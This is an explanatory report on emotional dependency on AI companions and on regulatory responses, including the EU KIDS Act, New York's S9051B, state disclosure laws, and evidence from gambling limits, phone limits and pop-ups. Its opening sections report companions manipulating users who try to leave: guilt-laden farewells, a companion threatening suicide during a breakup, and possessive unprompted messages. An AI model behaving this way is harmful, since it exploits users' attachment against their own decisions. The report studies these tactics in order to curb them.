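Someone who has known Jessie for 15 minutes has little reason to feel guilty about leaving, but long-term users may feel differently. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and 13 shared parts of their chat histories.

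One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her doubt her decision. Another tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her even though she knew it wasn't a real person. A different user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, so a company that wants to prevent such threats has to override what users create.

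The study had sixteen volunteers, some of whom had posted about their relationships online, so it cannot show how common this is. It does show that resistance to leaving can affect an actual decision to quit, which the experiment with Jessie could not test.

### Claims of need or feeling

Companions also made emotional appeals to users who were not trying to leave. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did.

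The best causal evidence against chatbots claiming to have feelings comes from a British trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot increased separation distress. But those versions also flattered people more, so the trial cannot show how much of the extra distress came from claims of feeling.

Telling users that the companion is a program does not seem to be enough to prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Users described guilt, obligation and grief towards companions they knew were artificial.

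Removing these claims would take away something some users value. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have a family that did not understand it. He said that this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

### Unprompted messages, voice and appearance

Most evidence on unprompted messages comes from users' accounts. One woman's companion sent notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. Another participant suspected that the platform sent her companion's messages partly to get her to chat, but she also took them as a sign that the chatbot needed company.

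Companies could easily test the effect of unprompted messages by turning them off for a random half of users and comparing the two groups' dependency scores a few months later. Until someone does, a sensible default would be to send only messages the user has asked for, such as appointment reminders.

The case for removing expressive voice is weaker still, because the MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant difference between an engaging voice, a neutral voice and text. Appearance may matter more to some users. One man wanted to quit the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because his companions could wave and move their mouths. No trial has tested whether removing such animation would help users like him.

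### The European Union's proposed KIDS Act

Article 14 of the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), it would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also stop them from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it.

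Covering general chatbots makes sense because children confide in them too. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

The test of likely dependency will be hard to apply. Roeingh notes that a chatbot can seem like a friend without claiming to be one, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Regulators also have little evidence to use. The trials so far tested adults, and the clearest effects were on attachment. A company could argue that nobody has shown its design causes dependency, while a regulator could argue that any design that increases attachment is likely to cause dependency.

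The proposed EU KIDS Act still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute supports the Act but asks for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified.

### New York's S9051B

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law, as published by the New York State Senate, adds an article to the state's General Business Law that prohibits "unsafe AI companion features for minors".

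Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the law bans twelve categories of chatbot features for minors and for any user whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who refuses an age check will get the version for minors. The law also covers general assistants, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

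The law is much more specific than the European proposal. This table compares both with the evidence:

| Feature | Evidence for removal | KIDS Act proposal | New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals at farewell | Experiments show that they delay leaving | Covered if likely to create dependency | Bans emotional appeals |
| Claims of need or feeling | A trial of relationship-seeking behaviour as a whole | Covered if likely to create dependency | Bans suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions |
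| Unprompted messages | Users' accounts | Covered if likely to create dependency | Bans unprompted emotional questions and content |
| Memory | Users' accounts, mostly null results in a trial | No reuse by default, with an exception for safety | Restricts use of personal information from earlier conversations |

Both sets of rules may not cover the most effective farewell in the experiments, in which the companion says it has one more thing to tell the user. The companion does not claim to have feelings, and the message works through curiosity rather than affection.

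New York's rules may also forbid replies that do no harm. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A chatbot telling a child that it is proud of them for sharing something could count as encouragement or as prohibited flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

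It is also unclear whether a single unexpected reply would break the law. If it would, a chatbot that flattered minors in one reply in a thousand would produce about a thousand violations per million replies. OpenAI's recent models have all failed more often than that on the company's own difficult tests of emotional reliance, although failures should be far less common in ordinary conversations.

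### The argument over memory

Memory can make a series of conversations feel like a relationship. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another grew fonder of her companion as it learned more about her. The Commission justifies restricting memory by saying that it lets chatbots accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

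Memory made little difference in the British trial, which provides the best trial evidence. But the participants were adults who used a new chatbot for four weeks, so the trial cannot rule out a larger effect on a 14-year-old who has confided in the same companion for a year.

Removing a chatbot's memory can also be dangerous. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot one night that she has been thinking about suicide, and the next day asks it how to find a new home for her dog. The question could be a warning sign given the earlier conversation, though on its own it seems to be only about pets. A chatbot that remembers the conversation can ask whether she is safe and help her reach someone, while one that has forgotten it will probably suggest an animal shelter.

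The European proposal has a safety exception that would let the chatbot use what she said. New York restricts the use of information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal matters if the user disclosed it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. She disclosed it 18 hours earlier, so the restriction appears to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a similar example, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use what the child said earlier to give a warning.

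A chatbot without memory will have trouble detecting dependency. For example, if a woman keeps complaining about her unreliable sister but never mentions calling her, the chatbot cannot point this out.

A narrower rule could let a chatbot use earlier disclosures to protect the user or answer a request, but not as proof of affection. The warning about peanuts would be legal, but a message saying the companion had been thinking all day about the user's parents' divorce would not. Companies would have to train models to distinguish these uses, and some cases would be unclear. Letting users see and delete what the chatbot remembers, as Namvarpour, Chang and Razi recommend, would help with privacy, but users attached to a companion may be the least willing to delete anything.

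For adults, the evidence is too weak to justify removing memory by default. For minors, the case for restricting it is precautionary, and any restriction should include a safety exception at least as broad as the one in the European proposal.

### Character.AI's restriction on under-18s

In October 2025, Character.AI went beyond removing single features and announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers could still use its characters in other formats, such as videos and stories.

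This was probably the largest removal of a companion from young users so far, but no published evidence appears to show whether they became less dependent. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have moved to another chatbot or claimed to be adults. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) makes a related objection to a British plan to bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots, which is that teenagers mostly confide in ChatGPT. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes blanket bans, arguing that they cut children off from useful tools.

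Removing a feature suddenly can itself cause distress. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reported reactions that resembled grief. Character.AI gave teenagers less than a month's notice before ending their access to open-ended chat, and those most attached to their characters probably found the change hardest.

Researchers could still study the effect of the age limit by comparing 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chat, with users who had just turned 18 and kept it. The two groups should otherwise be similar. Character.AI could invite both to answer a dependency questionnaire that includes questions about other chatbots. A clear difference between the groups would be good evidence of what the restriction did. The comparison would work only if the company knew users' real ages, and it becomes harder each month as the 17-year-olds turn 18 and regain access.

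## Limits on use in gambling and what they suggest for chatbots

Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers, it limited them to two hours a day. Gambling companies and regulators have about twenty years' experience with such limits, and researchers have run randomized trials with thousands of real customers. Many people will set a limit if a website asks them to, but the trials have not shown that asking makes them lose less money. An experiment with limits on phone use had better results.

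### Kinds of limit

A gambling limit can apply to deposits, losses, bets or time. Someone who deposits €50 and keeps betting the winnings may place €300 of bets in an evening but cannot lose more than the €50. A betting limit can therefore be much stricter than a deposit limit of the same size.

*Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 30 European countries. Nearly all had rules on limits, but only 11 made any limit mandatory. A mandatory limit can be one that customers must set before they play, as in Sweden, or a maximum set by the state, such as €200 a week at each operator in Belgium.

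A soft limit warns customers but lets them carry on, while a binding limit blocks further play or payment. Customers can often raise even a binding limit, so many rules delay any increase. The European Commission recommends that a lower limit take effect at once and a higher one no sooner than 24 hours after the request, by which time the urge to win back losses may have passed.

The strongest limit is self-exclusion, in which people ask an operator to bar them from gambling altogether, usually for a fixed period that they cannot cut short.

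### Trials that encouraged people to set limits

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested prompts to set a deposit limit on new customers of Paf, a gambling company based in Finland's Åland Islands. The company's website randomly assigned customers to see a prompt at registration, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slot machines. Depending on the timing, 22% to 45% of those who saw a prompt set a limit, compared with 6.5% of those who did not see one. But the prompts did not significantly reduce losses, either overall or among the most active tenth of players.

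Most of these customers had little spending to cut, since the typical one gambled on only three days. They could also set their limit at any amount, and about a third of those who set one later raised or removed it. These changes took effect after seven days.

The trial also tested the effect of prompting customers to set a limit, not the effect of the limit itself. The prompts led about 29% of customers to set a limit they would not otherwise have set. If those customers were typical spenders and a limit cut their losses by a fifth, average losses across all customers would fall by about 6%, which the trial was too small to detect.

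People who have already declined a limit are much harder to persuade. In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury studied 26,560 regular customers of four Australian betting sites who had opted out of setting one. Within five days of receiving a message about deposit limits, 0.71% set one, compared with 0.08% of those who received no message. The companies had to message about 160 people to get one more to set a limit. The wording of the message made little difference.

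The rule that had made these customers choose a limit or opt out seems to have worked better than the messages. When it took effect, the number of people setting a limit each month on one site rose from 4 to 187, according to the University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021).

How a website asks for a limit also affects the amount people choose. British sites typically offer a menu of amounts, some of them over £100,000. In 2020 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioural science to policy, tested two alternatives with the bookmaker bet365. It invited 45,000 customers to set a limit and randomly assigned them to the usual menu, a menu with lower amounts, or an empty box. Only 4% set a limit, but those who saw the lower menu or the box chose limits about 45% lower than those who saw the usual menu. They also deposited less over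 the next 30 days, by 4% with the lower menu and 18% with the box, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In a later trial, the Behavioural Insights Team added a commitment device to the limit-setting process. Deposits did not change, and fewer people set a limit. The team also reports that about one gambling account in five has a deposit limit and that more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000, which is too high to ever affect most people.

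None of these trials measured harm directly. Account records show how much someone deposited, but not whether they then missed a rent payment. To find that out, researchers would have had to give customers a questionnaire such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index.

### People who choose to set limits

Studies that compare limit-setters with other customers tend to be more favourable to limits. Medical Xpress' *Voluntary limit-setting can keep intense online gamblers in check* (2020) describes a study of more than 49,500 online gamblers. Among the heaviest gamblers, those who had set a limit were spending less a year later than those who had not. Two of the study's three authors worked for neccton, which sells player-protection software to gambling companies.

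Heirene and Gainsbury similarly compared 153 customers who set a limit with 153 who did not. The limit-setters reduced their bets and losses more, although the difference was clear only among light and moderate gamblers. But people who set a limit may have already resolved to cut down, and might have gambled less even without it.

The results from Paf show that comparing customers who set a limit with those who don't can be misleading. Among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not, even if they never raised it. Among customers prompted before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none. The limit worked the same way in both groups, but different people used it. Without a prompt, many of those who looked for a limit probably knew they had trouble controlling their spending. The prompt also attracted cautious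 people who would have spent little anyway.

Marionneau and colleagues think mandatory limits are probably more effective than voluntary ones because they apply to everyone. They report that uptake of voluntary limits ranges from about 1% to 90% across studies, and that people with gambling problems are more likely to set a limit but also set higher ones. In half the studies in an earlier review, people said they had continued gambling after reaching their limit. Canadian account data suggest that binding limits reduce spending more than non-binding ones. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a recent review, finds a gap in the evidence on long-term effects.

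### Norway's mandatory loss limits

In 2016 Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, became the first operator in the world to require a loss limit across all its games. Customers choose their own limit, up to 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to Norsk Rikstoto, which has a monopoly on horse-race betting.

Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025), in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, examined the records of 104,413 Rikstoto customers. Those who had chosen loss limits of up to 5,000 kroner in 2021 lost an average of about 3,100 kroner in 2023, and an algorithm rated 2% of them at moderate or high risk of gambling problems. Those who had chosen limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner lost an average of about 40,200 kroner, and the algorithm rated 46% of them at moderate or high risk.

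People who intend to bet heavily choose high limits, so these figures do not show that low limits protected anyone. The algorithm also considers limits when it rates risk, which makes the link between the two look stronger. A high limit is still a useful warning sign that a company could use to decide which customers to contact.

The estimated number of problem gamblers in Norway fell from 55,000 in 2019 to 23,000 in the next survey, according to Focus Gaming News' *Survey shows notable drop in gambling harm in Norway*. The introduction of Norsk Tipping's overall limit cannot explain the fall, because it came three years before the 2019 survey. The company later tightened its limits on casino games, which may have helped, but over the same period banks also blocked more payments to illegal operators, and illegal television advertising stopped.

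Evidence from Sweden relies on gamblers' own impressions. During the pandemic, the government temporarily imposed a weekly deposit limit on online casino games. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) surveyed 619 online gamblers. Of the 372 who knew the limit had affected them, 39% believed it had made them gamble less.

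Choosing one maximum for everyone is hard. In *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008) found that only 160 of 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin tried to exceed its deposit limits in two years. *One size does not fit all* argues that a uniform loss limit may be too loose for people on low incomes and too strict for those on high ones. Norsk Tipping now sets lower maximums for young adults. It reduced the limit for its youngest customers to 2,000 kroner a month in 2023 and lowered the limit for those aged 20 to 24 in 2025, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping to lower loss limit on under 24 accounts* (2025).

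### Switching operators and self-exclusion

A limit at one company does not stop anyone from gambling at another. In a Dutch survey, *Player limits in online gambling*, 45% of online gamblers had at least two accounts. Germany was the only country in the European comparison with a limit that applied across companies. That limit caps a person's total online deposits at €1,000 a month.

Norway's gambling monopolies make it harder to switch operators, but gamblers can still use foreign websites. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few of whom said they had gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit. The survey could easily have missed people who had stopped using Norsk Tipping because of the limit. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore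 gambling* reports that Norway's gambling regulator still fears that players who reach their limit will move to illegal foreign operators.

Self-exclusion has the same weakness, because someone who bars himself from one site can open an account at another unless the ban covers every operator. Britain and Sweden have national registers that block people from all licensed gambling sites, but a determined gambler can still use an unlicensed site or a friend's account. The recent review of harm-minimization tools calls for more research on how people fare in the long term after self-exclusion and on what operators do when someone breaks a ban.

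A conversation with a person may do more than a prompt on a screen. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports a randomized trial in which heavy gamblers received a phone call, a letter or no contact from Norsk Tipping. Over the following year, expected losses (the amount bet multiplied by the house's advantage) fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the control group. People in the phone group were also more likely to lower their loss limits.

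In Sweden, *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* found that 11% of an intervention group later excluded themselves, compared with 8% of a control group, and that 10% set a limit, compared with 5%.

### The phone-limit experiment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the closest digital evidence. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave a random 60% of them a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new or changed limit took effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, the tool closed the app, and most could get more time only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

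In *Digital addiction*, nobody had to set a limit, but 89% did, according to a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026). Over 12 weeks, the group with the tool used the six apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits that restricted their use.

The researchers interpret this as evidence of self-control problems, because someone who trusts herself to close Instagram after half an hour tomorrow has no reason to make her phone do it. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the tool.

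To find out whether use is also habit-forming, the researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes less per day than the control group, which suggests that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

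Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a mathematical model. The limits suggest that poor self-control directly adds 22 minutes of app use a day. Those minutes also strengthen the habit, which leads to more use later. Including this effect raises the total to 48 of the 153 minutes that participants spent on the apps each day, or 31%. The estimate assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true share would be higher.

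People with the tool also scored lower on an addiction questionnaire. They were less likely to lose sleep over their phones or to use them for longer than intended. Their general wellbeing rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

These limits probably worked better than the gambling prompts partly because a survey first asked participants how much they wanted to use each app, then encouraged them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Their participants also volunteered for a study of phone use, whereas Paf's customers had come to play slot machines. The app also did not record time on computers, so some participants may have moved part of their browsing to a laptop.

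### Why minutes are a poor measure for chatbots

Gambling losses leave a person poorer whatever their reason for betting, but whether time with a chatbot is harmful depends on how it is used. A time limit doesn't distinguish between an hour spent on a tax return, an hour spent seeking comfort after a funeral, and an hour spent in a roleplay that the user has repeatedly tried to quit.

A limit of one hour a day would cut short the housebound woman's conversations, which benefit her, and might stop the novelist mid-chapter. It would not help the student, who spends only ten minutes a day checking her text messages with the chatbot. A limit of five checks a day might help her, because she would have to decide which messages need a second opinion.

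Someone who keeps roleplaying with a chatbot until 4 a.m. may need a limit on the time of day rather than on total use. Finland bans gambling deposits between midnight and 6 a.m. Similarly, a user of a general assistant could block roleplay at night and still ask for help with a sick child, if the company could distinguish roleplay from other requests.

Binding limits are also riskier on chatbots than in gambling. Nobody urgently needs to place a bet, but a user might reach a limit while describing thoughts of suicide. Even after the limit takes effect, the chatbot should be able to help the user contact someone for support.

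People who use a chatbot as a tool can switch easily, since they can ask another one the same question for free. Switching is harder for someone attached to a particular companion, because a new one will not share their history. A limit on a single companion may therefore restrict the most attached users most. That could help them cut down, or it could cause them some of the distress that users felt when companies changed or withdrew their companions.

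### Existing limits on chatbots

Adults can already limit a chatbot app with Apple's Screen Time or Google's Digital Wellbeing, but Allcott and colleagues point out that users can usually override such limits immediately. Many companies also cap how many messages free users can send, mainly to control costs or sell subscriptions. A user who cannot stop can pay to continue at once, whereas gambling rules require a delay.

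Parents have somewhat stronger tools. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT, which let a parent block a teenager's linked account during chosen hours. Allcott and colleagues think such controls may suit teenagers better than voluntary limits, because many of them have not yet worked out how much use is good for them. But a teenager whose account is blocked can still use other accounts and chatbots.

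Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that researchers who studied teenagers' Reddit posts recommend personalized usage limits, usage tracking, and easy ways to leave a conversation. They did not test any of these measures.

The gambling and phone studies suggest a reasonable design for adults. The chatbot would ask new users whether they want a limit, without suggesting a high figure, and would help them choose one that matches how they want to use the chatbot. Users could lower the limit at once but would have to wait a day to raise it. The company could repeat the question after a month, when users know more about their habits.

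People may stay dependent even if they keep to a limit. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants had no clear effect on problematic use. People who choose their own limit because they want to cut down might benefit more than the paid volunteers in that trial.

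## Reality checks and friction in gambling and chatbots

A limit relies on a decision the user made earlier, while reality checks and friction act during use. A reality check interrupts a session to report the time or money spent, and friction makes it slower or harder to continue. Gambling companies have used both for years. Twelve American states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to tell users they are not human, most of them at fixed intervals. Pop-ups stop very few gamblers, and nobody appears to have published a test of the chatbot reminders.

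### Informing and delaying

Someone absorbed in a slot machine or a chatbot roleplay can lose track of time and carry on without deciding to. A pop-up that covers the screen breaks their absorption, shows how long they have been playing or chatting, and makes them choose whether to continue.

People notice pop-ups. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 92 students saw messages on gambling machines. Of those who saw a pop-up, 83% could recall what it said, compared with 15.6% of those who saw a static sign.

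A message with an "OK" button informs people but delays them by only a second or so, while a forced pause delays them without giving them any information. The same review covers an experiment that compared the two among 40 students playing video lottery games. Messages that corrected mistaken beliefs about the odds reduced those beliefs more than pauses did. Neither had a detectable effect on how the students gambled, though with so few students, only a large effect would have shown up.

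### A pop-up after 1,000 slot games

The best evidence from real play comes from an online gambling site that showed customers a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour. At first the pop-up said only that they had played 1,000 games and asked whether they wanted to continue. An early evaluation compared 400,000 sessions from before the site introduced the pop-up with 400,000 from afterwards. With the pop-up, 45 players stopped at exactly 1,000 games, compared with five without it. That is nine times as many, but still a small share of the few thousand players who got that far.

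In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) tested a better message on the same site. The new message added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise as a session goes on, and that a break often helps.

| Message | Sessions that reached 1,000 games | Stopped at once |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11,232 | 75 (0.67%) |
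| Improved | 11,878 | 169 (1.42%) |

The improved message doubled the number of people who stopped compared with the plain message, but more than 98% of sessions continued. Showing the improved message in about 130 long sessions ended one more session than the plain message would have.

Auer and Griffiths compared the three months before the message changed with the three months after, so something else may have changed too. They also changed several parts of the message at once, which makes it impossible to tell which part helped. Auer worked for neccton, a seller of player-protection software.

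Stopping at 1,000 games doesn't show that anyone was harmed less. A player who closed the game and reopened it ten minutes later would count as a success. Shorter sessions can also be more expensive. If the house keeps 5% of all bets on average, 1,000 games at 20p each cost a player about £10, while 200 games at £2 each cost about £20.

### Laboratory results and real play

A meta-analysis looks more encouraging. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 papers and found that pop-ups changed gambling behaviour by about 0.5 standard deviations, usually considered a moderate effect. They changed thoughts, such as mistaken beliefs and awareness of time, by 0.41 standard deviations. The effects on behaviour did not differ significantly between the 17 laboratory comparisons and the four from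 real play.

But a moderate standardized effect can describe a tiny change in how many people stop. The meta-analysis included the slot-machine study, in which the improved message raised the odds of stopping by a factor of 2.13. Auer and Griffiths converted this into standard deviations as follows:

effect size = ln(2.13) / 1.81 = 0.42

The formula uses only the ratio of the odds, so it would give the same result if the share of players who stopped had risen from 30% to 48%. It would turn the original pop-up's ninefold increase into about 1.2, which sounds enormous. The similar averages for laboratories and real play are therefore not evidence that pop-ups would stop a large share of real gamblers.

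Only two of the studies followed participants up, one for a week and the other for two. Results also varied a lot between studies. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes the evidence on generic pop-ups as mixed and cites one study in which negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling. In another study, warnings seemed to slow people down when they were winning but not when they were losing. This is discouraging because people trying to win back losses have the most reason to stop.

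The evidence on timing is no clearer. Auer and Griffiths cite one study that found a pop-up worked better after 60 minutes than after 15, 30 or 45, and another that found no difference between 30 and 60.

### Slogans and slower games

Slogans do even less than pop-ups because they don't interrupt people or show them anything about their own gambling. For years British betting advertisements carried the line "When the fun stops, stop", with "fun" in the largest letters. Philip Newall and colleagues tested it in three randomized online experiments, published in 2022, with sports bets and a roulette game. People who saw the slogan did not bet a smaller share of their money. By then the industry had switched to "Take time to think", and a later experiment by Newall and colleagues found no clear benefit from that slogan either.

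Slowing a game down can reduce a player's losses without persuading them to change their behaviour. Since October 2021, each online slot game in Britain has had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and since January 2025 most other online casino games have had to last at least five. Suppose a player bets £1 a game and the house keeps 4%. The player loses an average of £96 an hour at 1.5 seconds per game and £58 an hour at 2.5 seconds. The player could cancel out the benefit by betting £1.67 a game or by playing for an hour and forty minutes.

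Britain's Gambling Commission later reported that play had become less intense and that it saw no significant rise in stakes to make up for the slower games. These results are encouraging, but the rule applied to every licensed site at once, which left no comparison group, and it took effect alongside bans on automatic play and on celebrating losses as if they were wins. The rule also affects only fast players. Customers who took about an hour to play 1,000 games on the site Auer and Griffiths studied averaged 3.6 seconds per game, which the British rule would allow.

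### A pause before opening an app

An app called one sec adds friction at the start of a session. When a user taps Instagram, for instance, one sec makes them wait for the length of a breath, shows how often they have recently tried to open it, and asks whether they still want to. In a 2023 study, David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app they had chosen to restrict. By the sixth week, they also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first.

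The fall in attempts suggests that users did not simply learn to ignore the pause. But the study compared users with their own first week, when many had probably just decided to cut down. Riedel also makes the app. In a separate randomized experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested the parts of the pause one by one. The explicit option to leave had the largest effect, and a message asking people to reflect added little.

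TikTok's prompt shows that an interruption people did not ask for can have little effect. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents made public through Kentucky's lawsuit in 2024 show that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in the company's test. The documents also list better public trust as a measure of the tool's success.

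The two are only roughly comparable. The people who installed one sec wanted to use their phones less, while the teenagers on TikTok got a prompt they had not chosen. And one sec intervenes before the first video, when users don't yet have to stop watching anything.

### Delays within a chatbot conversation

Chatbots can also slow users down by delaying replies. A one-second delay on Chai made conversations 3% shorter. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a site where visitors compare chatbots and found that slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. Once a conversation was under way, the estimate that best isolates the effect of delay was too imprecise to show whether slower answers made people leave. Delays may therefore be better at discouraging casual questions than at shortening absorbing conversations.

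Friction can also be irritating. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to do short writing tasks with six kinds of friction. One made users draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and another hid the chatbot's text after 15 seconds. All six increased the workload and the time taken, but they also made people feel that the result was more their own. While designing the study, Chen and Gero dropped a long wait before each reply because it might feel like a punishment.

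Requiring users to draft an answer before consulting the chatbot might help a student who checks every text message with one, because she would practise using her own judgement. It would have no obvious benefit for a man who cannot leave a roleplay, since he already takes part by writing.

### ChatGPT's break reminders

In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions. In its published example, a pop-up mentions that the user has been talking for some time and asks whether they would like to pause. The two buttons under the question are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, but said it would keep adjusting the timing so that reminders feel natural and helpful.

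The slot-machine pop-up was blunter. It showed the number of games played and had a button that closed the game. ChatGPT's reminder gives no figure, and it is not obvious that either button ends the conversation. If the result of the one sec experiment applies here, a clear way to quit may matter more than the friendly question.

### What the laws require

State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) came first and requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. State of California's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) followed and adds a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows to be minors. The company must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. An earlier draft, summarized by the California Assembly, would have given the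 break reminder to everyone.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the intervals other states have chosen. China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025, ahead of measures planned for 2026. The draft is included for comparison.

| Place | Interval | Who gets the reminder | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, up to once a day, then every 3 hours | All users | Not a human |
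| California | Every 3 hours | Known minors | Take a break, and not a human |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | All users | An AI |
| Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Every 3 hours | Minors | An AI |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every 3 hours for adults, every hour for minors | All users | An AI |
| China (draft) | After 2 hours of continuous use | All users | Pause use |

The Chinese draft also called for reminding users that the content comes from an AI when they show signs of excessive dependence. This rule takes account of the user's condition, not just time spent, but it requires a reliable way to detect dependence.

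Hawaii also has a law, which brings the number of states to twelve. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The broadest laws, in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, regulate any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, according to Eichen in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. Connecticut's law has similarly broad wording, according to Tobey and colleagues, while most of the other laws regulate only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship. Since most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, the broader definition suits the problem better.

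The rules may soon become stricter for children in California. In September 2026 the governor signed further bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### Why three hours is a long time

Most users will never see a three-hour reminder. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports that more than 90% of the 404 companion users surveyed by Liu and colleagues said their sessions lasted less than an hour. By contrast, Bjørseth and colleagues note that New Zealand requires gambling machines to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes.

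A user can also spend three hours a day with a companion in twelve 15-minute visits. Neither New York's section on notices nor SB 243 defines when an interaction stops "continuing", so companies may decide that closing the app restarts the timer for notices. Milton and colleagues found that frequent visits are a better sign of self-described dependency than long ones.

Reminders every three hours will still reach some people who stay up all night roleplaying with a chatbot. These users are probably a small group with a high rate of problems, and three hours may be too late for them. Someone who starts at 11 p.m. would get the first reminder at 2 a.m.

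### No published test

OpenAI has not published the effect of its break reminders, and no independent trial of the legally required ones appears to exist. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York assemblyman Alex Bores explained the legislators' theory that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

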